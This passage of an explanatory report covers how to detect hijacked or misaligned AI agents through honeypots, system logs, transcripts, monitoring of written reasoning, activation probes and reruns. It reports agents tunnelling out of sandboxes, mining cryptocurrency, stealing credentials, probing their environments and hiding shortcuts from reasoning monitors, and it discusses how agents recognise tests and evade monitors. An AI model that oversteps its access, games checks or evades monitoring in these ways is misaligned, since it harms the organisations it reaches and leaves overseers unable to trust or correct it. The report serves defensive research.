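| File opened, with search agents | 5 | 1,001 | 0.5% |
| Password used, one agent tries it | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Password used, 100 agents try it | 4 | 100 | 4% |

The search agents reduce the likelihood ratio from 500,000 to about 500. A ratio of 500 would be excellent for most signals, but it is too low when only one session in 100,000 is harmful. The company can undo most of this drop by alerting only when someone uses a password from the file. The last two rows assume that four of the five thieves use one. The alert works well if one of the 1,000 agents that open the file tries the password, but poorly if 100 do.

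A harmless agent can use a planted credential, which honeypots assume only an intruder will do. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose a planted key it found, and lost its access. In another test, a legitimate agent running a different model read the planted key and didn't use it. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

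Roh and colleagues had better results with a harmless crawler, a program that follows links from page to page. In 117 runs, the router never classified it as an attacker. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate of misclassification could be as high as 2.5%. The crawler also had no task that a password could help with, so these runs are weak evidence of how the router would classify an agent trying to get past a login page for its user.

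Agents authorized to look for security weaknesses are especially likely to touch bait. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) added false clues and fake pages to web security puzzles without changing the solutions. Agents that still solved the puzzles typically needed about 20 extra turns, and some followed the decoys or submitted false answers. A company that tests its own systems with agents should therefore expect the tests to trigger alerts, and its analysts need to know which accounts the testers use.

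A company could also hide the bait from its search agents. That would prevent false alarms, but a hijacked search agent would never encounter the bait either. Or the company could keep the bait visible and make its response to an alert easy to reverse. Ghifiardi's server blocked a suspect for 15 minutes, which limits the damage if the suspect is harmless.

### Honeyval

Besides revealing intruders, honeypots can keep them busy while defenders study their methods. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) describes an old trade-off in honeypot design. Simple honeypots give scripted answers, which makes them safe but unconvincing. Elaborate ones look convincing, but they are usually real systems that an intruder can misuse. A language model can imitate a real system's answers without running the system, and Bridges and colleagues consider automated agents the most suitable target for honeypots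 that use one.

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 16 imitation web services, including a shopping cart and a message board. Five inexpensive models took turns answering the attackers' requests. The attackers were Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and a simple agent the researchers built and ran on two models. Each had a goal, such as deleting a database table. Their instructions said that the service might be a honeypot and told them to report it and leave if they thought it was.

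| Attacking agent | Requests to a scripted honeypot | Requests to a model-run honeypot | Model-run honeypots recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 71 | 22% |
| Simple agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 63 | 11% |
| Gemini CLI | 51 | 85 | 49% |
| Claude Code | 40 | 96 | 15% |
| Average | 31 | 79 | 24% |

The agents recognised scripted honeypots far more often than model-run ones and left them sooner. Gemini CLI seemed the best at recognising model-run honeypots, but it also mistook real services for honeypots. In a separate comparison, it reported a honeypot in 33% of runs against one model-run honeypot and 26% of runs against real services, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. An attacker who trusted these reports would abandon about a quarter of the real targets.

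On average, an attack cost 3.5 times as much as running the honeypot. GPT 5.4 Nano raised this average heavily, with a ratio of 8.9 to 1 in the defenders' favor, while the other four models averaged about 2.2 to 1. The cheapest attacker sometimes cost less than the honeypot, and only about a quarter as much when the honeypot ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

A defender who only wants to detect an intruder doesn't need 79 requests, because if an agent recognises a honeypot on its tenth request, the defender already has nine others to investigate. Recognition helps an attacker avoid detection only if it happens before the agent first interacts with the honeypot. Honeyval didn't test this because the researchers sent every agent straight to its target.

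### Planted instructions since 2024

In late 2024, two research teams introduced honeypots whose responses contained hidden instructions to AI agents. According to Pasquini and colleagues, one design tricked attacking agents into revealing themselves, and the other made them sabotage their own attacks. Both designs reversed the roles in hijacking, with the defender planting the instructions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposed a wider range of traps that exploit language models' biases and limited memory.

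Developers have since trained models and built harnesses to resist planted instructions. This protects a company's own agents from hijacking but makes attackers' agents harder to expose this way. A failed attempt can also warn the attacker. When Vero and colleagues set their honeypots to try planted instructions, the average rate at which attackers recognized the honeypots rose from 24% to 50%, and the average number of requests fell from 79 to 49. The honeypots also became worse at answering ordinary requests, passing 62% of functional tests instead of 84%.

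Ghifiardi deliberately avoided planted instructions and used an ordinary-looking key. The shibboleth traps described earlier likewise require information that a real service might need. An agent may take such bait because its own task leads it there, even if it ignores every planted instruction.

### Safety tests and clean results

A safety test can work like a honeypot for an organisation's own agent. For example, a tester might leave an administrator's password where the agent will find it, then check whether the agent uses it without permission. An attacker's agent has usually left evidence by the time it recognises a honeypot, but a misaligned agent that recognises the test and leaves the password alone produces the same record as a well-behaved one.

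Suppose a misaligned agent uses the password in 80% of tests that it believes are real, and never in tests that it recognises. If it recognises none, the chance that it passes five tests is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If it recognises each test independently with a probability of 24%, a figure borrowed from Honeyval's average, the chance rises to 0.9%. But if there is a 24% chance that it recognises all tests of this kind and a 76% chance that it recognises none, the chance that it passes all five is 24%. More tests of the same kind would hardly reduce that chance. Testing more copies of the model wouldn't help much, because copies are likely to recognise the same things.

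Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The models Prinos and colleagues tested attacked most of the traps they recognised. In the deterrence experiment, telling the models they were being evaluated improved Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour but barely changed Claude Opus 4's. However, models in a questionnaire had nothing to lose, whereas a misaligned agent that wanted to stay in use would have a reason to behave well when it recognised a test.

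An agent may also mistake a real system for a test, as Gemini CLI sometimes did. It might then behave well because it expects to be watched, or do something destructive because it believes nothing is real. Testers therefore need to know how often a model mistakes ordinary work for a test, as well as how often it recognises tests. Agents can be made better at recognising decoys, so a rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

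Untouched bait can be useful evidence against an attack if it is in the right place. In Ghifiardi's second design, the attacking agent left the planted key unused in only one of 20 runs. If harmless visitors almost never use the key, finding it unused has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, which reduces the odds of an attack by that agent by a factor of about 20. In his first design, the agent stole the records without touching any of the decoys, so untouched decoys were no evidence that the records were safe.

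The result also applies only to actors with a use for the bait. A hijacked agent told to forward the customer list can do so without opening "bank logins". A misaligned agent trying to raise its test score may ignore a bank password and tamper with the scoring program instead. To catch that agent, a tester would have to plant something that appears to change the score.

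## Network and system records of harmful actions

A honeypot detects only intruders who touch it. Ordinary network and system records cover much more, because most harm requires certain actions, whether a person or an AI agent takes them. An agent can work only during office hours and ignore a decoy file named "bank logins", but it can't steal a customer list without moving the data somewhere.

### Six actions and their records

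| Action | Where it shows up | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaves the organisation | Network logs of destinations and bytes sent | A backup to a new provider |
| An account gains privileges | Logs of permissions and credentials | An urgent repair |
| A machine makes a forbidden connection | Firewall logs | Badly configured software |
| Logs change or stop | Gaps in numbering, or silence from a machine | A full disk |
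| Computing use has no explanation | Processor use compared with scheduled jobs | A program stuck in a loop |
| Money reaches a new account | Payments compared with the supplier register | A supplier has changed banks |

These actions are about as common in agents' harmful activity as in people's, since a thief still has to copy the data and an embezzler still has to receive the money. But agents can change how common the actions are in normal activity. A research agent that visits hundreds of unfamiliar websites a day makes new connections routine on its machine. A server that needs only a few storage and software sites, however, has almost no legitimate reason to contact an unfamiliar computer, whether or not an agent is running on it.

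Recent intrusions suggest that agents mostly do what human intruders already did. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) describes a case, investigated by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, in which the attacker used more than 50 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, none especially novel. Elastic, which sells detection software, matched the stages of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its existing rules, including ones for stolen credentials and movement between groups of machines. Elastic's analysis is weaker evidence, because a vendor writing after an attack knows what to look for, and a rule that matches the attack may still fire too late to stop it.

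### Cryptomining on the training servers

A firewall detected misbehaviour by one agent whose developers weren't looking for it. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how the team built an agent called ROME. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and software rewards the successful attempts. The agent ran code in sandboxes, environments meant to be isolated from everything else, and the team's sandbox software included a proxy to control outbound traffic.

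Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers. The alerts included attempts to probe or reach the internal network, as well as traffic consistent with cryptomining (using computers to earn cryptocurrency).

The team first suspected a misconfiguration of the controls on outbound traffic or a break-in by an outsider. A break-in was a natural guess because criminals had been mining cryptocurrency on hijacked Alibaba Cloud machines for years, as Trend Micro describes. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

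The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their own telemetry and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the model's logs for those episodes, they found the agent starting the tool calls that led to the traffic.

In one episode, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. SSH is a standard program for controlling a distant computer. A firewall normally blocks strangers from connecting inwards, but in a reverse tunnel the inside machine makes the connection, and the outside computer can then send commands back through it. The agent also diverted graphics processors (GPUs) from the team's training work to mining cryptocurrency.

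Afterwards the team built training tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of agents completing them safely. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model.

### From the alert to the culprit

The firewall detected the violations without any information about who was responsible, so attributing them required a second set of records. Matching the two sets by time can be weak evidence if the server is busy. If agents run code on a server 10% of the time (an invented figure), five unrelated alerts would all coincide with that activity about once in 100,000 cases. If some agent is running code 95% of the time, that would happen in 77% of cases. A tool call that contains the same outside address as the firewall's alert is much better evidence than matching times.

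Even a perfect match between alerts and tool calls identifies only which program acted, not why. The ROME team reports that no task prompt asked for tunnelling or mining. But an instruction planted elsewhere in the agent's input could have produced the same alerts and tool calls, and only a record of what the agent read would reveal it.

The evidence about motive is even weaker. The team calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which suggests that mining and tunnelling were means to some other end. But it also found that the tasks required neither, and mining took computing power away from training, so it isn't clear what that end would have been. The case is good evidence that an agent can take serious unauthorised actions without being prompted to. It doesn't show that ROME wanted money or planned to escape, and firewall alerts and tool logs can't establish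 that it "freed itself", as Axios' headline put it.

In a similar case, Hugging Face detected an intrusion but didn't know which model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had stolen credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, working on a cybersecurity test.

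*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that OpenAI also changed its interpretation of the break-in. The company at first understood it mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Their motive is easier to understand than ROME's. To Hugging Face, though, a misaligned agent looked just like one run by an attacker, and the company had to revoke the stolen credentials and rebuild the compromised machines either way.

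The ROME team first suspected misconfiguration, but a misconfiguration doesn't rule out an agent's involvement. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth AI Hacking Incident Involving Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models breached outside systems during misconfigured evaluations. An investigator who stopped at the faulty setting would miss the model's role in the breach.

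### Harm that looks like ordinary work

ROME's cryptocurrency mining was easy to catch in one respect, because a training server has no legitimate reason to mine cryptocurrency. A hijacked mail agent that forwards the customer list looks less unusual, since it has permission for every step. The theft differs from the agent's normal work only in who receives the message and whether anyone wanted it sent. A company can write a rule about recipients only if it knows in advance which files are sensitive and who should get them.

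Small deliberate errors are harder to detect. A misaligned coding agent can weaken a security check in a file it has permission to edit, and the log will show an ordinary edit. Suppose an accounting agent makes 10,000 entries a month and gets ten of them wrong on purpose. An auditor who checks 200 entries at random has a 98% chance of missing any particular wrong entry, so the chance of missing all ten is about 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Checking 1,000 entries reduces this to 35%. An auditor who finds one will probably take it for an honest mistake, since agents make many of them.

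An attack can also consist of many steps that each look harmless. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a scenario in which automated probing blends into a company's legitimate automation for three days, and no single event looks urgent.

Suppose an attack has five steps, each ten times as common in attacks as in normal work. If one session in 100,000 is harmful, seeing one of these steps raises the odds of harm to only about 1 in 10,000. Seeing all five raises them to about even, but only if the steps are independent and the monitor can tell that they belong to one actor.

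Linking the steps is the difficult part. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion worked from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" and received their commands through public services, so their actions didn't share an obvious origin. The company still detected them by using language models to sort security telemetry and correlating several signals. This is encouraging evidence for linking weak signals, but it comes from one case, and the agents had already done a lot by the time the company detected them.

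### Logs that an agent can edit

Monitoring based on network and system records assumes that the records are true. Human intruders have long tried to disable monitoring first. Trend Micro found that cryptominers on Alibaba Cloud tried to uninstall the security software that comes with each machine. OpenAI's agents might have been able to do something similar. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Someone who holds a sensor's credentials may be able to send false reports in its name, though reading the credentials is not itself tampering.

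A hash chain, like the one in Sharif's proposal for signed agent records, makes tampering easier to notice. A hash function *H* turns each record and the previous digest into a new short digest:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*rᵢ*, *hᵢ*₋₁)

Here *rᵢ* is the *i*-th record and *hᵢ* its digest. If somebody changes record 50, its digest changes, and so does every later one.

An agent with full control of the machine can change a record in a hash-chained log and recalculate all the later digests, so the altered chain is still consistent. Signatures don't help if the signing key is on the same machine. The company therefore has to send digests somewhere the agent can't write. If it sends the latest digest every minute, the agent can rewrite at most the last minute of records unnoticed.

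A chain also can't reveal an action that the machine never recorded, or a record that was false from the start. The best check on those is a second record from a system that the agent doesn't control, which in ROME's case was the cloud firewall. Even an agent that could edit every file on the training server would have had to send its traffic through the firewall. An alarm should also go off when a sensor that normally reports every minute stops, since it has either broken down or been deliberately silenced.

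Keeping a separate copy of the logs doesn't protect them if one administrator account controls both the machines and the logs. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure, and an attacker with that much access may be able to delete the separate copy too. The log store needs its own accounts, with credentials that the agent's systems don't hold.

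### Minutes to attack, hours to respond

An accurate record is of limited use if nobody acts on it in time. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) collects recent measurements from several companies. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike, the security company that introduced the measure, gave an average of 1 hour 58 minutes in its 2018 report and 29 minutes in its 2026 report.

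On the defenders' side, Columbus gives the times for a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer-run non-profit. AI agents did most of the work after the initial break-in.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Fastest breakout in CrowdStrike's 2026 report | 27 seconds |
| Complete attack by an AI agent on an Amazon honeypot | 12 minutes 42 seconds |
| Average breakout in CrowdStrike's 2026 report | 29 minutes |
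| Break-in to data theft, Unit 42's fastest cases | 72 minutes |
| DIVD detects its attack | 19 minutes |
| DIVD makes its first response | 19 hours |
| DIVD contains the attack | another 9 hours |

DIVD detected the attack reasonably quickly. People spent the other 28 hours planning and carrying out a response, and the volunteers had to assemble in person. A large company with a night shift should be much faster, but it would still struggle to respond within 12 minutes.

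These figures don't measure the effect of AI alone. CrowdStrike's breakout times cover criminal intrusions in general, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, described the 27-second case as "human speed with better tools". Several of the other figures are record times, not typical ones. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, states that the hype about AI "didn't deliver a sea change for practical defense". But defenders who take 19 hours to respond are too slow to stop a 72-minute theft, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

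The volume of activity has changed more clearly. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers estimates that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person at a keyboard. At that rate, an agent would issue about 250 commands in the ten minutes an analyst might take to read an alert.

Sleep and weekends now mostly slow down defenders rather than attackers. Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, runs from Thursday 9 July until the following Monday, when the security team cut network access. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents did much of the damage within 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

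Faster alerts wouldn't have fixed everything. On 27 June, twelve days before the first action against Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its own agents. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges with hindsight that this was the wrong decision.

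### When to block first

Software can block an action before anyone reads the alert, but it will sometimes block honest work. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the extra damage if the response waits for a person, and *C* the cost of wrongly blocking the work. Blocking first is cheaper on average when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that only 5.8% of them were genuine risks. If an alert has a 5.8% chance of being genuine, blocking first is cheaper on average when waiting on a genuine risk would cost more than about 16 times as much as a wrong block. For example, if wrongly stopping an agent for an hour costs £500, waiting would have to cost more than roughly £8,100.

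Actions vary widely around that average. A reverse tunnel gives an outsider immediate access, and ROME had already used its tunnel by the time the team found it. A rule that lets training servers contact only approved addresses could have blocked the connection immediately, and when such a rule blocks something by mistake, the usual result is a failed download. Payments to a new account are also good candidates for an automatic hold, because a supplier can normally wait a day while somebody checks, whereas stolen money may be gone within minutes. So are new administrator credentials that don't match any approved request. During the OpenAI incident, a model in a separate test run created such a credential using signing keys that other agents had left behind.

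If an agent diverts ten GPUs that cost £2 an hour each to cryptocurrency mining, an hour's delay costs £20, far less than stopping a training run by mistake. An analyst can therefore review a mining alert before anyone stops the run, as long as nothing else is wrong. The ROME case didn't meet this condition, because the mining was accompanied by probes of the internal network.

Mistaken blocks can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

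An employee who can't open a file will probably call the help desk, but a blocked agent that is left running could look for another route. Sabin reports that in one of OpenAI's training runs, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken. It therefore seems safer to pause the agent as well as block the action, and to suspend its credentials until somebody has read the alert. A company can do this with its own agents, whether hijacked or misaligned. If an attacker runs the agent, the company can only cut off access and expect the agent to try again.

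## Written reasoning, transcripts and internal signals

Once a company pauses a suspicious agent, it can investigate the agent in ways it couldn't investigate an employee. It can read a transcript of what the agent read and did, along with any reasoning the model wrote. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can also record activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. And it can restart the agent from the same point a hundred times, with one detail changed, to find out what caused the behaviour.

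The victim of an outsider's agent gets almost none of this:

| Evidence | Company renting a model | Company running the model itself | Victim of an outsider's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Yes | Yes | Only commands and messages that reach its systems |
| Written reasoning | As much as the supplier exposes | Yes | No |
| Activations | No, only the supplier has them | Yes | No |
| Repeated runs | Yes, until the supplier changes the model | Yes | No |

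If the attacker rents the model, its supplier may hold the missing records, as Anthropic did for GTG-1002.

### The polygraph

A polygraph is the closest an employer can get to reading an employee's mind. It records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Lying can make people anxious, which changes these responses, but an innocent person may be anxious too, especially if she thinks the examiner suspects her.

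The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the expected results for an agency that tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The likelihood ratio of a failed test is about 5 at the sensitive setting and 51 at the strict one. Both figures are generous, because the council assumed an accuracy index (AUC) of 0.90, which is higher than it thought polygraphs could achieve. The council concluded that the test wasn't accurate enough to rely on for screening staff, and warned that overconfidence in it could lead agencies to relax other precautions.

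Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but the council pointed out that they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, and the polygraph has no such follow-up. A company monitoring AI agents can follow up by scanning every session with a cheap monitor, reading the transcripts it flags and rerunning the sessions that still look suspicious. This makes a mediocre monitor much more useful than a mediocre polygraph. But follow-up tests only weed out false alarms. Harmful sessions that the monitor misses never reach the second test, so they get through, as do spies who pass the polygraph.

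### Tracing a planted instruction

A complete transcript contains the company's instructions, the user's requests, every document the agent read, every tool call with its result, and the agent's replies. No employer has a comparable record of an employee, because some of what employees read is on paper and some of their conversations are in person.

Suppose an invoice agent pays £8,000 into an account that isn't in the supplier register. An investigator searches the transcript for the account number and finds that it first appears in a PDF invoice, in a sentence telling AI assistants that the supplier has changed banks. The number isn't in the user's request or the company's instructions, and the agent opened the PDF two steps before it made the payment. This is good evidence of hijacking, and rerunning the session without that sentence could confirm it. From the payment log alone, the investigator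 would learn only that the agent paid a new account.

If the number had first appeared in the user's request, the investigator would need to question the user. If it had first appeared in the agent's tool call, the agent might have made it up or miscopied it from the invoice. A misaligned agent could also produce a transcript like the second one.

Failing to find a planted sentence is weaker evidence than finding one, because the transcript may be incomplete. The agent may have read the sentence in an earlier session and saved it in its long-term memory, in which case the investigator would have to find the session that produced the note. In long sessions, some harnesses replace early messages with a summary, which may omit the sentence. The company should store the original text, including copies of web pages that might change later. Even a complete transcript doesn't establish who wrote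 the sentence, since somebody may have broken into the supplier's email.

Investigators also have to find the right transcripts. When Anthropic first searched for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, it missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the gap in August 2026 while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missing set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

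The wider search found all four known incidents again, but it could only find cases that left the signs the first scan checked for. People couldn't have done the second stage, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take about 767,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work.

Raw transcripts can also make up for a monitor that fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped a filter from blocking or recording dangerous requests. Anthropic still had the chats, so it could later scan them with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. These were chats with human contractors, but an agent's operator could lose its alerts in the same way.

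### What written reasoning leaves out

A transcript shows what an agent did, and written reasoning may show why. Models often need to write down intermediate steps to solve hard problems, so a plan to cheat may appear in the text before the agent carries it out. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the reasoning together with the agent's actions and scores how suspicious they are. If the score passes a threshold, a person reviews the session.

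*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that monitoring an agent's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In the study, GPT-4o watched for cheating on programming tasks by o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model. A monitor can therefore be less capable than the agent it monitors, at least when the agent writes down what it intends to do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) later introduced tests of how well chain-of-thought monitoring works as models get more training and more time to reason.

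Models don't write down everything that influences them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models on problems that included a difficult medical diagnosis task. It looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning first, so the model couldn't have settled on the answer beforehand and then written a justification. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct diagnoses, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

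Considering a patient's sex isn't wrong, so this experiment doesn't show models hiding misconduct. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to be more reliable when a model has to spend many steps in a row on the thing the monitor is looking for. Planning to break into a database probably requires this, while following a planted instruction to replace one account number with another probably doesn't.

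### Google's accidental penalty

A model's written reasoning becomes less reliable if training penalizes its content. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its work. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses this run, which was small and not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often words related to hacking appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading software, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused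 the drop in discussion.

A monitor could easily have mistaken this for progress. Signs of shortcuts are not quite the same as shortcuts, but suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, there would be 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would fall from 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would rise from 11 to 46. A monitor that only read the reasoning would show a small improvement, and one that counted suspicious words would show a large one.

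The penalty also made reasoning that mentioned no shortcut weaker evidence of honest work. If a monitor caught every shortcut the model mentioned and raised no false alarms, finding nothing would have reduced the odds of a shortcut by a factor of nine at the start of training, but by a factor of less than three at the end.

Anthropic has made mistakes like Google's. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one technical error exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the software that calculated rewards. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research, which published the post, adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on written reasoning, and that OpenAI seems to have avoided such mistakes.

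A model's written reasoning may become less informative even when only its final answer is penalised. In the small experiments in *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its final answer that it had cheated, and such mentions disappeared from its reasoning too.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's, so a company can't assume a result from one developer's models applies to another's. Some researchers are trying to train models to write reasoning that is easier to monitor, as in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026).

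### Classifiers that read activations

Activations may show something that the written reasoning omits. As a model processes each token (a word or part of one), it computes thousands of numbers at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers go with harmful requests or actions. In its simplest form, it gives each token the score

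*s* = **w** · **x** + *b*

where **x** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of weights learned in training and *b* is a constant. It then averages the scores over the whole text and raises an alert if the result passes a threshold. This is cheap because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

Averaging a probe's token scores works badly on long texts. If 50 harmful tokens each score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a request of 100 tokens, but less than 0.0001 in one of 900,000. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem with a probe that scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score. The paper compares both kinds of probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the requests as text.

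| | Averaging probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short requests for cyberattacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attack requests in very long texts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that develop over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
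| Missed attack requests disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The window probe is much better than the averaging probe on long texts, but it still misses many disguised requests. It also raises almost ten times as many false alarms on harmless security questions as on ordinary coding requests. The probe seems to respond partly to the subject of hacking, regardless of the user's purpose. The polygraph has a similar fault, since it responds to anxiety whatever the cause.

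Probes can also be used together with language models. Kramár and colleagues tried sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the cases where the probe was uncertain. This combination had a lower error rate than using Flash on every request, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

These probes checked only users' requests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent probe that also checks the agent's own work. The researchers built it for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe updates its score at every token and uses information from earlier in the session, so it can raise an alert before the agent finishes a response. The researchers divided sessions into chunks, such as a single request or action, and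 used a language model to label each chunk as harmful or safe.

The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions. Running the probe slowed Beam's text generation by only 0.6%, though it needed an extra graphics processor.

The test left out chunks that the labelling model couldn't classify with confidence, which are probably the ones a monitor would struggle with most. False alarms would also be a serious problem if the probe worked alone. If one session in 100,000 were harmful and the probe flagged 5% of the rest, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms for each harmful session. Ordinary sessions should cause fewer, because the researchers set the threshold using difficult ones, but the company would still need a second check.

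Both studies concern people who use a model for cyberattacks, so they are most relevant to a supplier whose customers include attackers. Such a probe seems less likely to detect a hijacked mail agent, because forwarding a customer list doesn't look like hacking. Training a probe to detect misaligned aims would require reliable examples of them, and developers have few. Polygraph researchers had a similar problem. They rarely knew for certain who was lying in real cases, so they mostly tested their method on mock crimes.

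### Running the same session again

A company can come close to returning an agent to an earlier point in its work and erasing its memory of what it did next, which an employer can't do with an employee. The company saves the transcript, files and databases as they were at that point, restores them and lets the agent continue. The agent may act differently each time, so the company has to compare how often each behavior occurs over many runs.

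Bürger and colleagues used this approach to measure the influence of a patient's sex. If a result occurs at a rate *p*₁ when a certain detail is present and at a lower rate *p*₀ when it is absent, the share of results that depended on the detail is at least

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Suppose an agent emailed the customer list to an outside consultant, and an investigator suspects that a sentence in a document the agent had read caused the leak. The agent sends the list in 90 of 100 runs with the sentence and 30 of 100 without it, so *R* = (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 67%. The sentence was responsible for at least two-thirds of the leaks in runs that included it, but removing it wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent often sends the list anyway. The calculation can't establish whether the original leak was among those two-thirds. Bürger and colleagues stress this limit and make claims only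 about many runs together.

Rare behaviour is hard to reproduce. If an agent steals data once in 10,000 runs, there is about a 1% chance that it will do so at least once in 100 reruns. The company also can't rewind a supplier's website or a customer's replies, so it has to simulate them. Alfano and colleagues warn that simulated tools can contradict earlier events in long sessions. The agent might then recognise the rerun as a test, as some agents recognise honeypots, and behave differently.

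Reruns are also useful before anything has gone wrong. Alfano and colleagues built an automated tester that could restore an earlier point in a session, change what a tool had returned and try again. The tester got Beam to pursue 84 of 100 harmful objectives, while an older method with the same number of attempts got it to pursue 54. The tester had other advantages, so rewinding may explain only part of the difference.

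### The people who read the alerts

Developers already use AI to monitor their own agents. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reads the whole conversation, including the written reasoning and the results of tool calls. IT Brief UK reports that it covers 99.9% of the agents' traffic and sends people only the sessions that look problematic. In one case, OpenAI found from the transcripts that its own instructions had encouraged the problematic behaviour. OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported independently. That is a fairly easy test, since employees can report only what they notice.

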